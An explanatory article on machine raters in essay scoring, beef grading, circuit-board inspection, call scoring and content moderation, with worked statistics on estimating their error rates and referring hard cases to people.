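# Automated Rating and Quality Control at Work: Accuracy, Human Oversight and Who Checks the Machine

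## Rating and inspection tasks given to machines

Rating means giving an item a score, a grade or a pass/fail verdict according to some standard. Quality control is the wider practice of checking whether goods or work meet a standard and acting on the result. Teachers, meat graders, factory inspectors and call-centre supervisors long did this by eye and ear, but employers and public bodies have since handed much of it to machines. A *machine rater* is any automated system that rates items, such as a camera in a meat plant or a language model reading a transcript.

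Essay-scoring programs read pupils' written answers and award points, as in the Texas state tests known as STAAR. In beef grading, a camera photographs the cut ribeye and estimates its marbling, the flecks of fat that help decide whether a carcass sells as Prime, Choice or the cheaper Select. Circuit-board inspection uses cameras to look for bad solder joints. Call-scoring software reads transcripts of customer calls and judges how the employee, usually called the agent, handled them. Content moderation means judging posts against a platform's rules. At Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, software carries out most of the millions of daily removals, according to Meta's *How technology detects violations* (2023).

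### Why organisations check work

Some work needs a rater because no answer key exists. *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021), a guide from the large American testing organisation ETS, opens with the point that an essay is seldom simply right or wrong, so somebody has to judge what level of skill it demonstrates. For factory work, the quality-control handbook of Western Electric, the telephone-equipment maker, defines inspection as examining a quantity of product to decide whether to pass it to the user or do something else with it, such as scrap or repair it. The handbook also treats inspection as a check on the process. If the people running the line have kept the process under control, the product should pass inspection without delay, and if it doesn't, something has gone wrong earlier in the process.

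Human raters also make many mistakes. *DVQI* (2023), a paper presenting a commercial board-inspection system, cites a Sandia National Laboratories study in which inspectors missed 20 to 30 per cent of defects across several kinds of task. One remedy is a second rating. Measurement Incorporated's *The Quest for Consistency* explains that testing companies have two people score the same answer, and test their scorers on benchmark answers with agreed scores. On the circuit-board line in *Detecting Manufacturing Defects in PCBs via Data-Centric Machine Learning* (2023), one operator checks every pin the machine flags, and a second rechecks the pins the first calls bad.

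Organisations review only part of their work when reviewing all of it would cost too much. Call-centre evaluators typically review under 5 per cent of calls, according to *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026). All three researchers did the work at Observe.AI, which sells call-scoring software. Factories use a formal method called acceptance sampling, which the US military first applied to bullets in the Second World War. Testing a bullet used it up, so the military could not test them all, but shipping them untested would have risked failures in battle. In acceptance sampling, an inspector draws a random sample from a lot and uses the results to accept or reject the whole lot. The purpose is to decide whether the lot is likely to be acceptable, not to estimate how good it is, according to *What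 is Acceptance Sampling?* in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute.

### Three kinds of machine rater

Machines reach their ratings in quite different ways, and the way matters because it settles what being wrong would consist in.

Some raters measure a physical property. *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (Pfab and Rothering, 2025) describes circuit-board lines where an optical machine photographs each soldered spot, works out quantities such as how far a part has shifted or turned, and compares them with limits that a test engineer has set. Anyone with a good enough instrument could repeat the measurement, but a correct measurement can still lead to a wrong verdict, because engineers choose the limits and revise them as they improve the line. A part may sit slightly outside its limit on a board that an operator then finds sound. The industry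 calls this a "false call", and false calls make up about 99 per cent of the flagged joints in the paper's dataset.

Essay-scoring engines have mostly worked by imitating human scorers. The Center for Assessment's *Balancing Skepticism and Utility in Machine Scoring* explains that machines typically use existing human scores to find the features of an answer, and the weight on each feature, that best reproduce those scores. They typically don't compare the answer with the scoring guide, as a human scorer is supposed to do. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that Texas built its system from 3,000 answers that people had scored in two rounds. A good rating for such an engine is the one a person would have given. If the original scorers undervalued a strange but excellent essay, an engine that undervalues it too will count as accurate.

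Language models have also made it practical to write the rubric (the list of criteria) in ordinary words and have the model apply it. In call scoring, the rubric consists of questions such as whether the agent greeted the customer. The systems that Mayilvaghanan and colleagues tested return a yes or no, a confidence figure from 0 to 100 and some coaching notes. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2025), in *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, write that the approach appeals to test makers because it saves developers the work of handcrafting the features that older engines needed.

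Developers need human scores to build an engine that imitates human raters, and they can hold some of those scores back to test it. A language model given a rubric doesn't need them, so a buyer can start rating people's work without ever having compared the model with a person. Cipriano, Huggins-Manley and Lu (2026), in *You Can Use AI to Create Assessments in a Snap. You Shouldn’t*, tell teachers to have someone score a sample of answers independently before trusting the tool. A written rubric also doesn't ensure that the model responds only to what is in it. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues took 3,000 real transcripts and changed details that should not matter, such as the agent's name, the politeness of the phrasing or a note of past scores, while keeping the substance the same. Between 5.4 and 13.0 per cent of the yes/no verdicts flipped, depending on the model.

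Products often combine these approaches. The beef cameras on the US Department of Agriculture's list of approved instruments (USDA, 2025) measure physical quantities such as ribeye area, but they also predict the official marbling score, which began as a grader's judgement.

### The basic terms, on four carcasses

Beef grading is a convenient example for defining the remaining terms because its grades have numerical boundaries. Under USDA's current procedure (2026), Choice begins at a marbling score of 400, measured in units called degrees. Suppose a plant wants to know which carcasses reach Choice, ignoring age and other defects, and treats an expert grader's reading as correct. That reading is the *reference standard*, the judgement treated as correct when testing a rater.

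The camera gives one carcass a marbling score of 410, which makes it Choice, but the expert reads 340. This is a *false accept*, a faulty item that the rater passes. Another carcass gets 380, which makes it Select, but the expert reads 450. This is a *false reject*, a sound item that the rater fails or flags, and the seller loses money. Both call for an *override*, in which a person replaces the machine's rating. Under USDA's rule, the grader overrides the camera's marbling score when the two readings differ by 40 degrees or more and the difference changes the grade.

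The camera scores another carcass at 400, and the expert scores it at 380. This is technically another false accept, but the camera's grade stands because the gap is only 20 degrees. A carcass like this, on the border between two grades, is an *edge case*. The term also covers items unlike those the makers used to build or test the machine. The last carcass yields no usable image, so a certified employee grades it by eye. Passing an item from the machine to a person for a decision is a *referral*.

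Expert graders are a less reliable standard than the example suggests. According to Beef Research, an industry research site, a 1978 report by Congress's auditors found that USDA's grading by eye lacked accuracy and consistency, and predicted that the problem would last until someone developed objective instruments. USDA approved two such camera systems in 2006, but to be approved they had to predict the marbling assessments of five USDA expert graders. A panel is presumably more consistent than one tired grader on a fast line, but USDA still judged the instruments by how well they agreed with people.

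### The path of one item

A Texas pupil's essay passes through every stage that an automated system can have. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) sets out the route. Before the test counts for anyone, educators agree on model answers for each score point, and these guide the training of the human scorers. The engine trains on answers and human scores from a trial of the questions. Once pupils have sat the real test, the engine scores every answer in English. (People score all of the Spanish tests.)

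The engine gives each score a confidence value, an estimate of how closely the score matches the one a human would give. If that value reaches a set cut-off, or *threshold*, and nothing else looks odd, the engine's score can stand. Answers with lower confidence go to a trained scorer, and the agency notes that many of them lie on the border between two score points. The engine also sends people any answers that are blank, mostly copied, off topic or full of words absent from its training examples. Human scorers receive at least a quarter of all answers in each subject, partly so that the agency can monitor the engine. When a person scores an answer, that score is the official one, so an override needs no special procedure.

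The last stage is the *appeal*, a request by an affected person or body to have a rating reviewed. A parent who doubts a score can ask the school district, which may request a human rescore for a fee. The agency waives the fee if the score changes.

In Texas, a low confidence value sends the pupil's work to a human reader. Elsewhere, crossing a threshold can lead to a penalty. Meta (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system that determines whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a human reviewer. If that system acts too readily, the company removes millions of innocent posts, but if it acts too reluctantly, a lightly altered copy of a false story stays up. For a given model, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, so someone has to decide how much of one to accept to reduce the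 other.

Pfab and Rothering studied a second model, placed between the optical machine and the manual inspection station to clear boards that the first machine had wrongly flagged. They wanted it to let through no more than 1 per cent of the real defects while sparing operators at least 40 per cent of the false calls. The target for missed defects is stricter because a missed defect does harm later, whereas a needless inspection only wastes an operator's time.

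Several parties control these steps. The vendor builds the rater, and for beef grading it must also explain to USDA how the instrument works before anyone may use it. Under federal rules reproduced by FindLaw (2025), the department also approves the instrument's use in each plant. The employer or public body typically decides what to buy, where to set the threshold and how many reviewers to pay, and the reviewers see the cases the system sends them. A person who is rated tends to get involved only at the appeal, even when the rating affects pay and promotion, as call scores do. If the machine wrongly accepts a part such as a solder joint, a customer may discover the error when the product fails.

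Outside checkers have the most authority in beef grading. USDA's *Data Requirements* (2024) gives the department's own grader the final decision and requires the plant to report every override, with the size of the disagreement and an image of the ribeye, so that officials can learn what causes overrides. In a separate programme, a certified plant employee applies the grades with the camera's help, and the USDA grader checks a sample from each shift. European Union law requires online platforms to have qualified staff supervise decisions at the appeal stage, where complaints may not be decided "solely on the basis of automated means" (quoted in Verfassungsblog, 2024).

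### The case for delegation, and a difficulty

The most obvious reason to delegate rating to machines is to save money. Texas redesigned its tests to include six to seven times as many open answers. It hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 the next year, The Texas Tribune reported. Officials estimated that using only human scorers would have cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year, according to the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*. For call centres, McKinsey's *AI mastery in customer care* estimates that automation would cut quality assurance costs by more than half and score with over 90 per cent accuracy, compared with 70 to 80 per cent for manual scoring. McKinsey bases these estimates on its early work in a field where it sells advice, and it names no reference standard for the accuracy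 figures.

Consistency is a better-supported argument for using machines, at least in meat grading. A research review reported in The National Provisioner, a trade magazine, found instruments much more consistent than visual grading, with less variation between graders and between plants. Consistent instruments can still be inaccurate, since a badly calibrated camera makes the same mistake on every carcass.

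Machines can also rate far more items than people can. People post billions of items a day on Facebook and Instagram, too many for any workforce of reviewers to read as they arrive. A call centre that used to review one call in twenty can have a machine score every call, so an agent's rating no longer depends on which few calls the evaluator picked. This advantage is the hardest to dismiss, because most of those calls would otherwise not be rated at all.

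People who inspect items also notice problems, and this can be lost when a machine takes over the inspection. On the circuit-board line, boards that pass the optical machine move straight to the next process, and boards that fail go to the manual station. The operators there can catch every false reject (a good board that failed) but never see a false accept (a defective board that passed). If the plant adds a second model to clear more boards, they see even fewer boards. The station's records also lack the defects that the optical machine passed, because those boards are never labelled there. To find such defects, someone has to pull out passed boards, ideally as a *random audit sample*, a set of items picked by chance, regardless of the machine's score, and rated again by people.

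An organisation loses more when a machine replaces its human reviewers than when they continue to check some of the work. A call centre gives up little if its evaluators still listen to one call in twenty, and Texas still uses human readers for a quarter of its answers. Content moderation may be moving towards replacing its reviewers. Meta has acknowledged that reviewers tend to decide better than its technology in ambiguous cases, and that their labels help to improve the technology. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta undertook to keep people in charge of the most complex decisions, including final appeals over disabled accounts.

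By November, Meta staff were describing problems with content moderation to the *Guardian*, in interviews summarised by Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. They said that some teams had shrunk to half their former size, and one insider who tried to raise a problem found that the teams responsible no longer existed. Meta replied that its newest systems make 13 per cent fewer mistakes than humans on average and find 10 per cent more violations. Both accounts could be true, because average accuracy can improve while the handling of nuanced cases gets worse. One employee said that it was now much more difficult to reach someone able to help, especially with a highly nuanced case.

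## How a machine rater's error rate is estimated

Meta's figure of 13 per cent fewer mistakes is an estimate, as any such figure has to be, because nobody knows the right verdict on every post. To make the estimate, people rate some of the items again, treat their own verdicts as the reference standard, and infer from the comparison how often the machine errs on the rest. The estimate can be badly wrong if they choose a poor measure of agreement or the wrong items, or if their own verdicts are unreliable.

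### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is *exact agreement*, which *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) defines as the proportion of responses to which the machine and the human give the same score:

exact agreement = items with the same score from both raters ÷ all items

Suppose two raters each inspect the same 100 circuit boards. Both pass 92 and both fail 2. Each also fails 3 boards that the other passes. Their exact agreement is high, at 94 per cent, but each rater failed 5 boards and only 2 of those were the same. A rater that passed every board without inspecting it would agree with the first rater on 95 per cent of them.

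*Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each rater passes boards. If each passed 95 per cent of them at random, both would pass a given board 90.25 per cent of the time (0.95 × 0.95) and both would fail it 0.25 per cent of the time, so they would agree on 90.5 per cent of boards. Kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) ÷ 0.095, or about 0.37. The rubber stamp has a kappa of 0. If each rater had failed half the boards and they had still disagreed on only 6 per cent, kappa would have been 0.88. Because kappa depends on how common faults are as well as on how good the raters are, a buyer should hesitate to compare kappas from two plants with very different fault rates.

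With essay scores, there are several ways to disagree, and a gap of one point matters less than a gap of four. *Quadratic weighted kappa* takes account of this. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) gives the formula:

quadratic weighted kappa = 1 − Σ(w × O) ÷ Σ(w × E), where w = (u − v)² ÷ (L − 1)²

Here u and v are the two raters' scores, and L is the number of score levels. O is the share of items with that pair of scores, E is the share expected by chance, and the sums run over every possible pair. On a five-level scale, a one-point gap has a weight of 1/16 and a four-point gap has a weight of 1. With only two levels, every disagreement has a weight of 1 and the formula reduces to Cohen's kappa, so the two board inspectors' kappa is still 0.37.

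According to *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement*, values above 0.70 generally count as acceptable in working essay-scoring systems, and those above 0.80 as strong. These cut-offs need some care because, as *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) notes, the measure is sensitive to the spread of scores and the choice of scale, and squaring the gaps between scores may not reflect how serious the rubric considers them.

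A machine can also put essays in much the same order as people do while marking everyone down a little. The *standardised mean difference* picks this up:

standardised mean difference = (mean machine score − mean human score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

The standard deviation, a measure of spread, usually pools the two sets of scores. If human scorers average 2.5 points and the machine 2.3, with a standard deviation of 1, the standardised mean difference is −0.2. Errors that cancel out don't affect this measure. The two board inspectors each failed 5 boards, so their standardised mean difference is 0, although they disagreed about most of the boards that either failed.

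### Ten thousand items

Exact agreement and kappa count a false accept and a false reject equally, though one is usually more serious than the other. For example, a machine might inspect 10,000 items, of which 2 per cent are faulty, and catch 90 per cent of the faulty items while passing 97 per cent of the sound ones.

| | Machine flags | Machine passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 180 | 20 | 200 |
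| Sound | 294 | 9,506 | 9,800 |
| Total | 474 | 9,526 | 10,000 |

The machine rates 96.9 per cent of items correctly, which is less than the 98 per cent that passing every item would achieve. Its kappa is 0.52. Only 180 of the 474 items it flags, or 38 per cent, are faulty, because there are 49 sound items for every faulty one and so even a low rate of false rejects produces many of them. A manager who treated every flag as correct would estimate the fault rate at 4.7 per cent, more than twice the true figure, and would still ship 20 faulty items.

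A machine rater can agree closely with human reviewers and still miss every fault. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), who all work at the company Lumivate, studied both a chatbot that takes food and drink orders and the automatic check built into it. Human reviewers read a batch of 100 test conversations and confirmed 23 defects, such as mishandled order confirmations, but the automatic check had flagged none of the conversations.

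The language model that scored the conversations flagged a suspected bug in 125 of a set of 220. But the company based the final pass/fail verdict on other signals, so a conversation failed only if the chatbot crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. Testing the language model alone would have produced a much lower error rate than testing the final verdicts.

### What each kind of sample can estimate

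Suppose the plant sends all 474 flagged items to reviewers who never make mistakes. They find 180 faults and 294 false rejects, so they know exactly how often a flag is right. But they can't tell how many faults the machine missed, because they never see the items it passed. The flagged items would be the same whether the machine had missed 20 faults, as it did here, or 2,000.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for what a set of checked items establishes with no assumptions about the unchecked ones. In this example, it puts the fault rate between 1.8 per cent, if every passed item is sound, and 97.1 per cent, if every passed item is faulty. The upper figure is implausible, but the reviewers' results don't rule it out. Statisticians call the error that comes from checking only selected items *verification bias*. The low-confidence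 answers that Texas sends to human readers have the same limitation, because the engine picked them.

Suppose an auditor also picks 300 of the 9,526 passed items at random. The chance that the sample contains none of the 20 faults is about (1 − 300/9,526)²⁰, or 53 per cent, in which case even an honest and careful audit would find nothing wrong.

Under the *rule of three*, if n randomly chosen items contain no errors, one can be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n. This is because, if the error rate is p, the chance of n clean items in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is roughly 3/n. So 300 clean items give 95 per cent confidence only that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. A rate of 1 per cent would mean about 95 faults in the passed pile. The machine would then have caught only 180 of 275 faults, or 65 per cent, while the plant believes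 it catches nearly all of them. The auditor would have to check about 1,300 passed items to have a 95 per cent chance of finding even one of the 20 faults.

The rule also works when a machine has no successes in a test. Zhang and colleagues used it to set an upper limit of 13 per cent (3/23) on the share of defects the chatbot's check was catching.

A random audit sample drawn from all 10,000 items gives an unbiased estimate of the fault rate, but a sample of 300 would contain only about 6 faults, and probably none that the machine passed. It's usually better to sample the flagged and passed items separately and weight the results. If reviewers find 180 faults by checking all the flagged items, and one fault in a sample of 300 from the 9,526 passed items, that one represents about 32 faults among the passed items (9,526 ÷ 300), and the estimated total is 180 + 32 = 212. This estimate is imprecise,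 since a second fault in the sample would have raised it to 244.

Choi and colleagues tested a finer version of this design on a language model's answers to exam questions, grouping the answers by the model's stated confidence. With 200 human checks, the estimate of the model's accuracy was typically off by 2.5 percentage points when each group's share of the checks matched its share of the answers, and by 4.6 points when every group got the same number of checks. The stated confidence was often badly wrong, but that didn't bias the estimate, because the checkers sampled at random within each group.

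Appeals give the most distorted view of a machine rater's errors because people appeal against verdicts that hurt them. A parent asks for a rescore when a mark looks too low, but rarely when it looks too high. Appeals therefore reveal false rejects but very few false accepts, except where a third party can complain, as when a user reports an abusive post that the platform left up.

The share of appeals that succeed doesn't show how often the machine is wrong either, because it depends on who appeals. Suppose the 474 flagged items are posts that a platform removed, 294 of them wrongly. If 60 of the wronged users appeal and only 10 of the others do, 86 per cent of appeals will succeed. If appealing is so easy that 90 of the others also appeal, the success rate drops to 40 per cent, even though the machine is the same. The platform can conclude only that there were at least 60 wrongful removals,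 assuming that its appeal reviewers got them right.

### Correcting an observed rate

Once someone has measured how often the machine errs on faulty items and on sound ones, it is possible to work back from the share it flags to the share that is really faulty. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978, for medical screening tests. Call the true fault rate f, the share of faults that the machine catches c, and the share of sound items that it passes s. The flagged pile consists of the faults it catches plus the sound items it wrongly rejects:

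flagged share = c × f + (1 − s) × (1 − f)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the algebra, which is just a matter of solving for f:

f = (flagged share + s − 1) ÷ (c + s − 1)

For the 10,000 items, this gives (0.0474 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.97 − 1), which is 0.0174 ÷ 0.87, or 2 per cent.

The correction recovers the true rate exactly in this example because the machine's error rates are given. In practice people estimate them, and when faults are rare the result depends heavily on the estimate of s. If a test had put s at 96 per cent instead of 97, the corrected fault rate would have been 0.9 per cent, and at 98 per cent it would have been 3.1 per cent. Errors of this size are common, because a test on 300 sound items typically misses the true value of s by about a percentage point. Errors in c matter much less. Putting c at 80 per cent instead of 90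 gives a fault rate of 2.3 per cent.

If s is low enough, the corrected rate is negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI reviews of scientific papers, sets the estimate to zero whenever the machine flags fewer items than its false alarms alone should produce. The threshold in that study was 3.2 per cent, based on 3 mistakes in 94 test cases. For a check that never flags anything, like the one on the ordering chatbot, the formula gives zero divided by zero.

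Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, added a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the machine's measured error rates as well as in the flagged share. In their simulations, intervals built on the uncorrected rate almost never contained the true value, while the corrected ones did about 95 per cent of the time. They also showed that the correction still works if the test batch and the working batch have different fault rates. A factory can therefore measure c on a batch with many known faults instead of waiting for faults to turn up at a rate of 2 in every 100.

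But this works only if the machine's error rates are the same in both batches, and they may not be. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had language models judge two other models' answers to exam questions. A perfect judge has a c + s − 1 of 1, and one that guesses has 0. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. When the scores differ like this, applying the judge's error rates on one model's answers to the other's can do more harm than leaving the results uncorrected. In the biology test, it produced a confident ranking of the two models in the wrong order. A plant that measures its camera's error rates on last year's boards and applies them to a new design takes the same kind of risk.

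### Combining many machine ratings with few human ones

Rogan and Gladen's method uses human ratings only to estimate the machine's error rates, while newer methods also use them as direct evidence about the items being rated. The best known of these is *prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) reports that statisticians have since placed it in a much older tradition of survey sampling.

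In the basic form of the method, the machine rates every item and people rate a random sample. The estimated fault rate is the machine's overall rate plus the average gap in the sample, measured as the human verdict minus the machine's. If people check 1,000 of 10,000 items, on average they will find 20 faults where the machine flagged about 47 items, a gap of −2.7 percentage points. The machine's overall rate is 4.7 per cent, so the estimate is 2.0 per cent. The machine's bias cancels out because it appears in both parts of the sum with opposite signs.

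An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. In this example, the basic version is actually worse than throwing the machine's ratings away and using the human sample alone. The machine rejects so many sound items that the gap between the two verdicts varies more from item to item (a variance of 0.031) than the human verdicts do (0.020). The usual remedy is to give the machine's ratings a weight, λ, usually between 0 and 1:

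estimate = human fault rate in the sample + λ × (machine's rate on all items − machine's rate in the sample)

Suppose that, by bad luck, the 1,000 sampled items include 25 faults, and the machine flags 60 of the 1,000. The machine flags 6.0 per cent of the sample but only 4.7 per cent of all items, which suggests that the sample has more faults than average. Setting λ to 0.35, close to the best value here, lowers the estimate from 2.5 per cent to about 2.1 per cent. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the machine is biased.

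The method assumes that the gap in the sample is typical of the gap elsewhere. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) lists this as its first assumption: the checked and unchecked items must come from the same population, and people must choose which ones to check at random. Suppose the plant instead used the 474 flagged items as its sample. The machine flagged all of them and people found 180 faults, a gap of −62 points, so the basic formula would put the fault rate at minus 57 per cent. That figure is clearly impossible, but a less biased sample would give a wrong figure that looked plausible.

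Under the method in Kim's *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), an organisation can select items at random but check some kinds more often than others, as long as it sets the chances itself. Each checked item then counts for one divided by its chance of selection, just as a single fault in the passed pile counted for 32. Because the organisation knows those chances, the estimate is valid even if the machine predicts human ratings badly. But every item needs some chance of selection. Boards that pass the optical machine on the circuit-board line have none, and weighting can't make up for that.

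*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adjusts each item's chance of being sent to a human rater as the audit proceeds. Items whose human ratings are hard to predict get a higher chance, but every item's chance stays at or above a fixed minimum. The auditor can stop as soon as the estimate is precise enough without invalidating the confidence interval, as stopping early would with an ordinary one. In a test on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on chatbots' answers, the method needed about 870 human labels to reach the same precision as the best rival method did with 1,100.

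Such savings depend on knowing where the machine is likely to be wrong. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) reports a case in which sampling mostly the items with the highest model uncertainty gave a less precise estimate than sampling uniformly at random.

### How much human checking a machine can save

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) considered a language model that judges whether another model's answers are right, with people checking a random sample. They proved that if the judge's verdicts are correct no more often than the other model's answers are, no unbiased estimation method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many machine ratings are added.

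How far a machine judge reduces the number of human labels needed depends on ρ, the correlation between human and machine verdicts. Each human label can be worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) labels used without the judge. Under the theorem's condition, ρ² cannot exceed one half, so each label is worth at most two. Intuitively, if the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model it is judging, a large part of its output reflects its own errors.

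The proof covers any yes/no rating, so it applies to the 10,000 items, of which 98 per cent are sound. The machine rates about 96.9 per cent of them correctly, which meets the proof's condition. The correlation gives a limit of about 1.5, so 300 human checks can be at most as informative as 450. To exceed the two-to-one limit, a machine has to be right more often than the items are sound, which gets harder as faults get rarer. A camera checking a very good production line has much the same difficulty as a language model judging a better model.

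Dorner and colleagues also calculated that, on two standard tests of language models, machine ratings could cut the number of human labels needed by less than half, except when leading models judged a far weaker one. They proved that for any agreement rate below 100 per cent, however high, there are cases in which the machine's ratings save no human labels.

The theorem allows a higher limit where checking is much easier than doing the work. If the machine makes only a tenth as many mistakes as there are faults (say, 20 mistakes and 200 faults in the 10,000 items), the limit rises from 2 to 20. Some inspection tasks may well be like that.

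The judges in those tests are now old, but newer ones have given broadly similar results. Choi and colleagues had eight language models check one another's answers, making 56 pairings on each of two benchmarks, and compared the Rogan and Gladen method with a plain random audit. Using the machine judge reduced the number of human labels needed in 6 of the 56 pairings on a text benchmark and in none on a benchmark with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged about 84 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using its judgements and correcting for its errors would have taken four times as many human labels as the random audit.

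Lee and colleagues also found that none of seven judges beat human-only rating on Chatbot Arena, although a small model did on another benchmark. By Choi and colleagues' formula, the Rogan and Gladen method would need about twice as many human labels on the 10,000 items as a random audit. The method performs worse than the combined estimate because it does not directly use the faults people find while measuring the machine.

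Kim turned the same mathematics into a planning rule. Suppose an organisation would need 200 human ratings without a machine, and the machine's ratings account for 70 per cent of the variation in the human ones. With 2,000 machine ratings, it needs 65 human ratings, and with an unlimited number it would still need 60. That minimum is about 134 for the 10,000-item machine, which accounts for only a third of the variation. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that planners who treat machine ratings as though they were human ones will choose samples that are too small.

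These limits apply to the work of checking the machine. A plant may still save a great deal by letting it do the rating.

### When the reference standard is wrong

Human checkers also make mistakes, which the example has so far ignored. Suppose the people who audit the 10,000 items catch 75 per cent of faults, about as many as the Sandia inspectors did, and wrongly fail 1 per cent of sound items. If they checked every item, they would report 150 real faults and 98 false ones, a fault rate of about 2.5 per cent. That is fairly close to the true rate, but only because the two kinds of mistake partly cancel out.

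The auditors' mistakes distort the machine's measured performance far more. If the machine's mistakes are unrelated to theirs, it will flag 135 of the 150 real faults and about 3 of the 98 that the auditors reported wrongly, so it will seem to catch 56 per cent of faults when it actually catches 90 per cent. A larger audit would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it. Choi and colleagues show that the Rogan and Gladen correction also works for human raters, provided that someone has measured their error rates on carefully adjudicated cases. Without those measurements, a single human rating per item is generally not enough to recover the true rate.

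A machine looks more accurate than it is when it makes the same mistakes as the people it is compared with, as an essay engine may do with the scorers it imitates. This can also happen if reviewers see the machine's answer first. Spurthi Tallam, a software engineer writing in the Hindustan Times, describes an experiment in which a model's suggestions shifted crowdworkers' labels towards its own answers, so the model scored better when researchers tested it against those labels. An auditor who wants an independent check should rate the item before seeing the machine's rating.

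Errors in human essay scores limit how closely any machine can agree with them. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, shows how to use data from two human raters to estimate the highest quadratic weighted kappa that a perfect machine could reach against such scores. Uto shows that this limit can be higher than the agreement between two humans, which is often treated as the ceiling, because a perfect machine would add no errors of its own. In the standard theory of test scores, if two scorers correlate at 0.70, perfect scores would correlate with either of them at about 0.84 (the square root of 0.70). A machine that agrees with a scorer better than a second scorer does may therefore still have considerable room to improve.

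One way to handle human error is to collect several ratings of each item. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) develops a method that works with multiple human labels, any of which may be wrong. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) uses no reference standard and relies on several imperfect measurements. But comparing raters won't reveal a mistake they all make, and different language models often share errors.

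Some disagreements between raters aren't mistakes. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates the ambiguity of an item from the habits of particular raters and from leftover noise. Extra ratings average out the noise, but they can't settle what an ambiguous item should have scored. Tallam gives the example of a public-service chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because the rules are accurate, and another fails it because a citizen who followed it would apply too late. Someone in authority has to decide what the answer was supposed to do before anyone can count errors. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) observes that prediction-powered methods tend to deal with errors in labels and not with the choice of definition, so they offer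 little help with that decision.

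## How difficult cases are passed to people

Machine raters tend to make many mistakes on a few awkward items and few on the rest, which an average error rate doesn't show. If an organisation can identify the awkward items, it can refer them to people and let the machine decide the others. The share of items the machine decides without referral is its *coverage*. The older referral methods predict only whether the machine is likely to get an item wrong, but good referral also depends on predicting whether a person is likely to get it right.

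### Choosing what to refer

The simplest method is a fixed rule. A beef plant refers any carcass without a usable image to a person, and the circuit-board line sends every board that fails the optical machine to the manual station, however obvious the fault. Such a rule guarantees that a certain kind of item will reach a person, even if the machine's confidence values are worthless, but it can only cover problems that someone has foreseen.

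Referral by low confidence goes back to C. K. Chow, who worked on character recognition and published the theory in 1957 and 1970. Chow let the machine decline to decide, which engineers call the *reject option*. (The name is confusing here, because the machine is declining to rate the item, not failing it.) Suppose a wrong verdict costs 1 and a referral costs c. The aim is to minimise

average cost = share of items the machine decides wrongly + c × share of items it refers

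Suppose a wrong verdict carries a penalty of 1 and referring an item to a person carries a penalty of c. If the machine gives its most likely verdict a probability p, accepting that verdict carries an average penalty of 1 − p. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the resulting rule that the machine should refer the item whenever p is 1 − c or less. If c is 0.2, it refers every item for which p is 0.8 or less. The penalty for referral can also vary between items, since a long transcript takes more time to review than a short one.

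In inspection, a false accept usually costs more than a false reject, so the rule needs two cut-offs. Suppose a false accept costs 10, a false reject 1 and a referral 0.5. If an item has a probability q of being faulty, passing it costs 10q on average and failing it costs 1 − q. Passing is cheapest when q is below 5 per cent, failing is cheapest when q is above 50 per cent, and referral is cheapest in between. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, describe existing moderation systems that work this way, removing posts above the upper cut-off, keeping those below the lower one and sending the rest to reviewers.

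Chow's rule takes no account of whether a person would do better on a particular item. *Learning to defer* does. In the version that Mozannar and Sontag published in 2020, developers train the rater and the referral rule together to minimise

total errors = machine's errors on the items it keeps + people's errors on the items it refers

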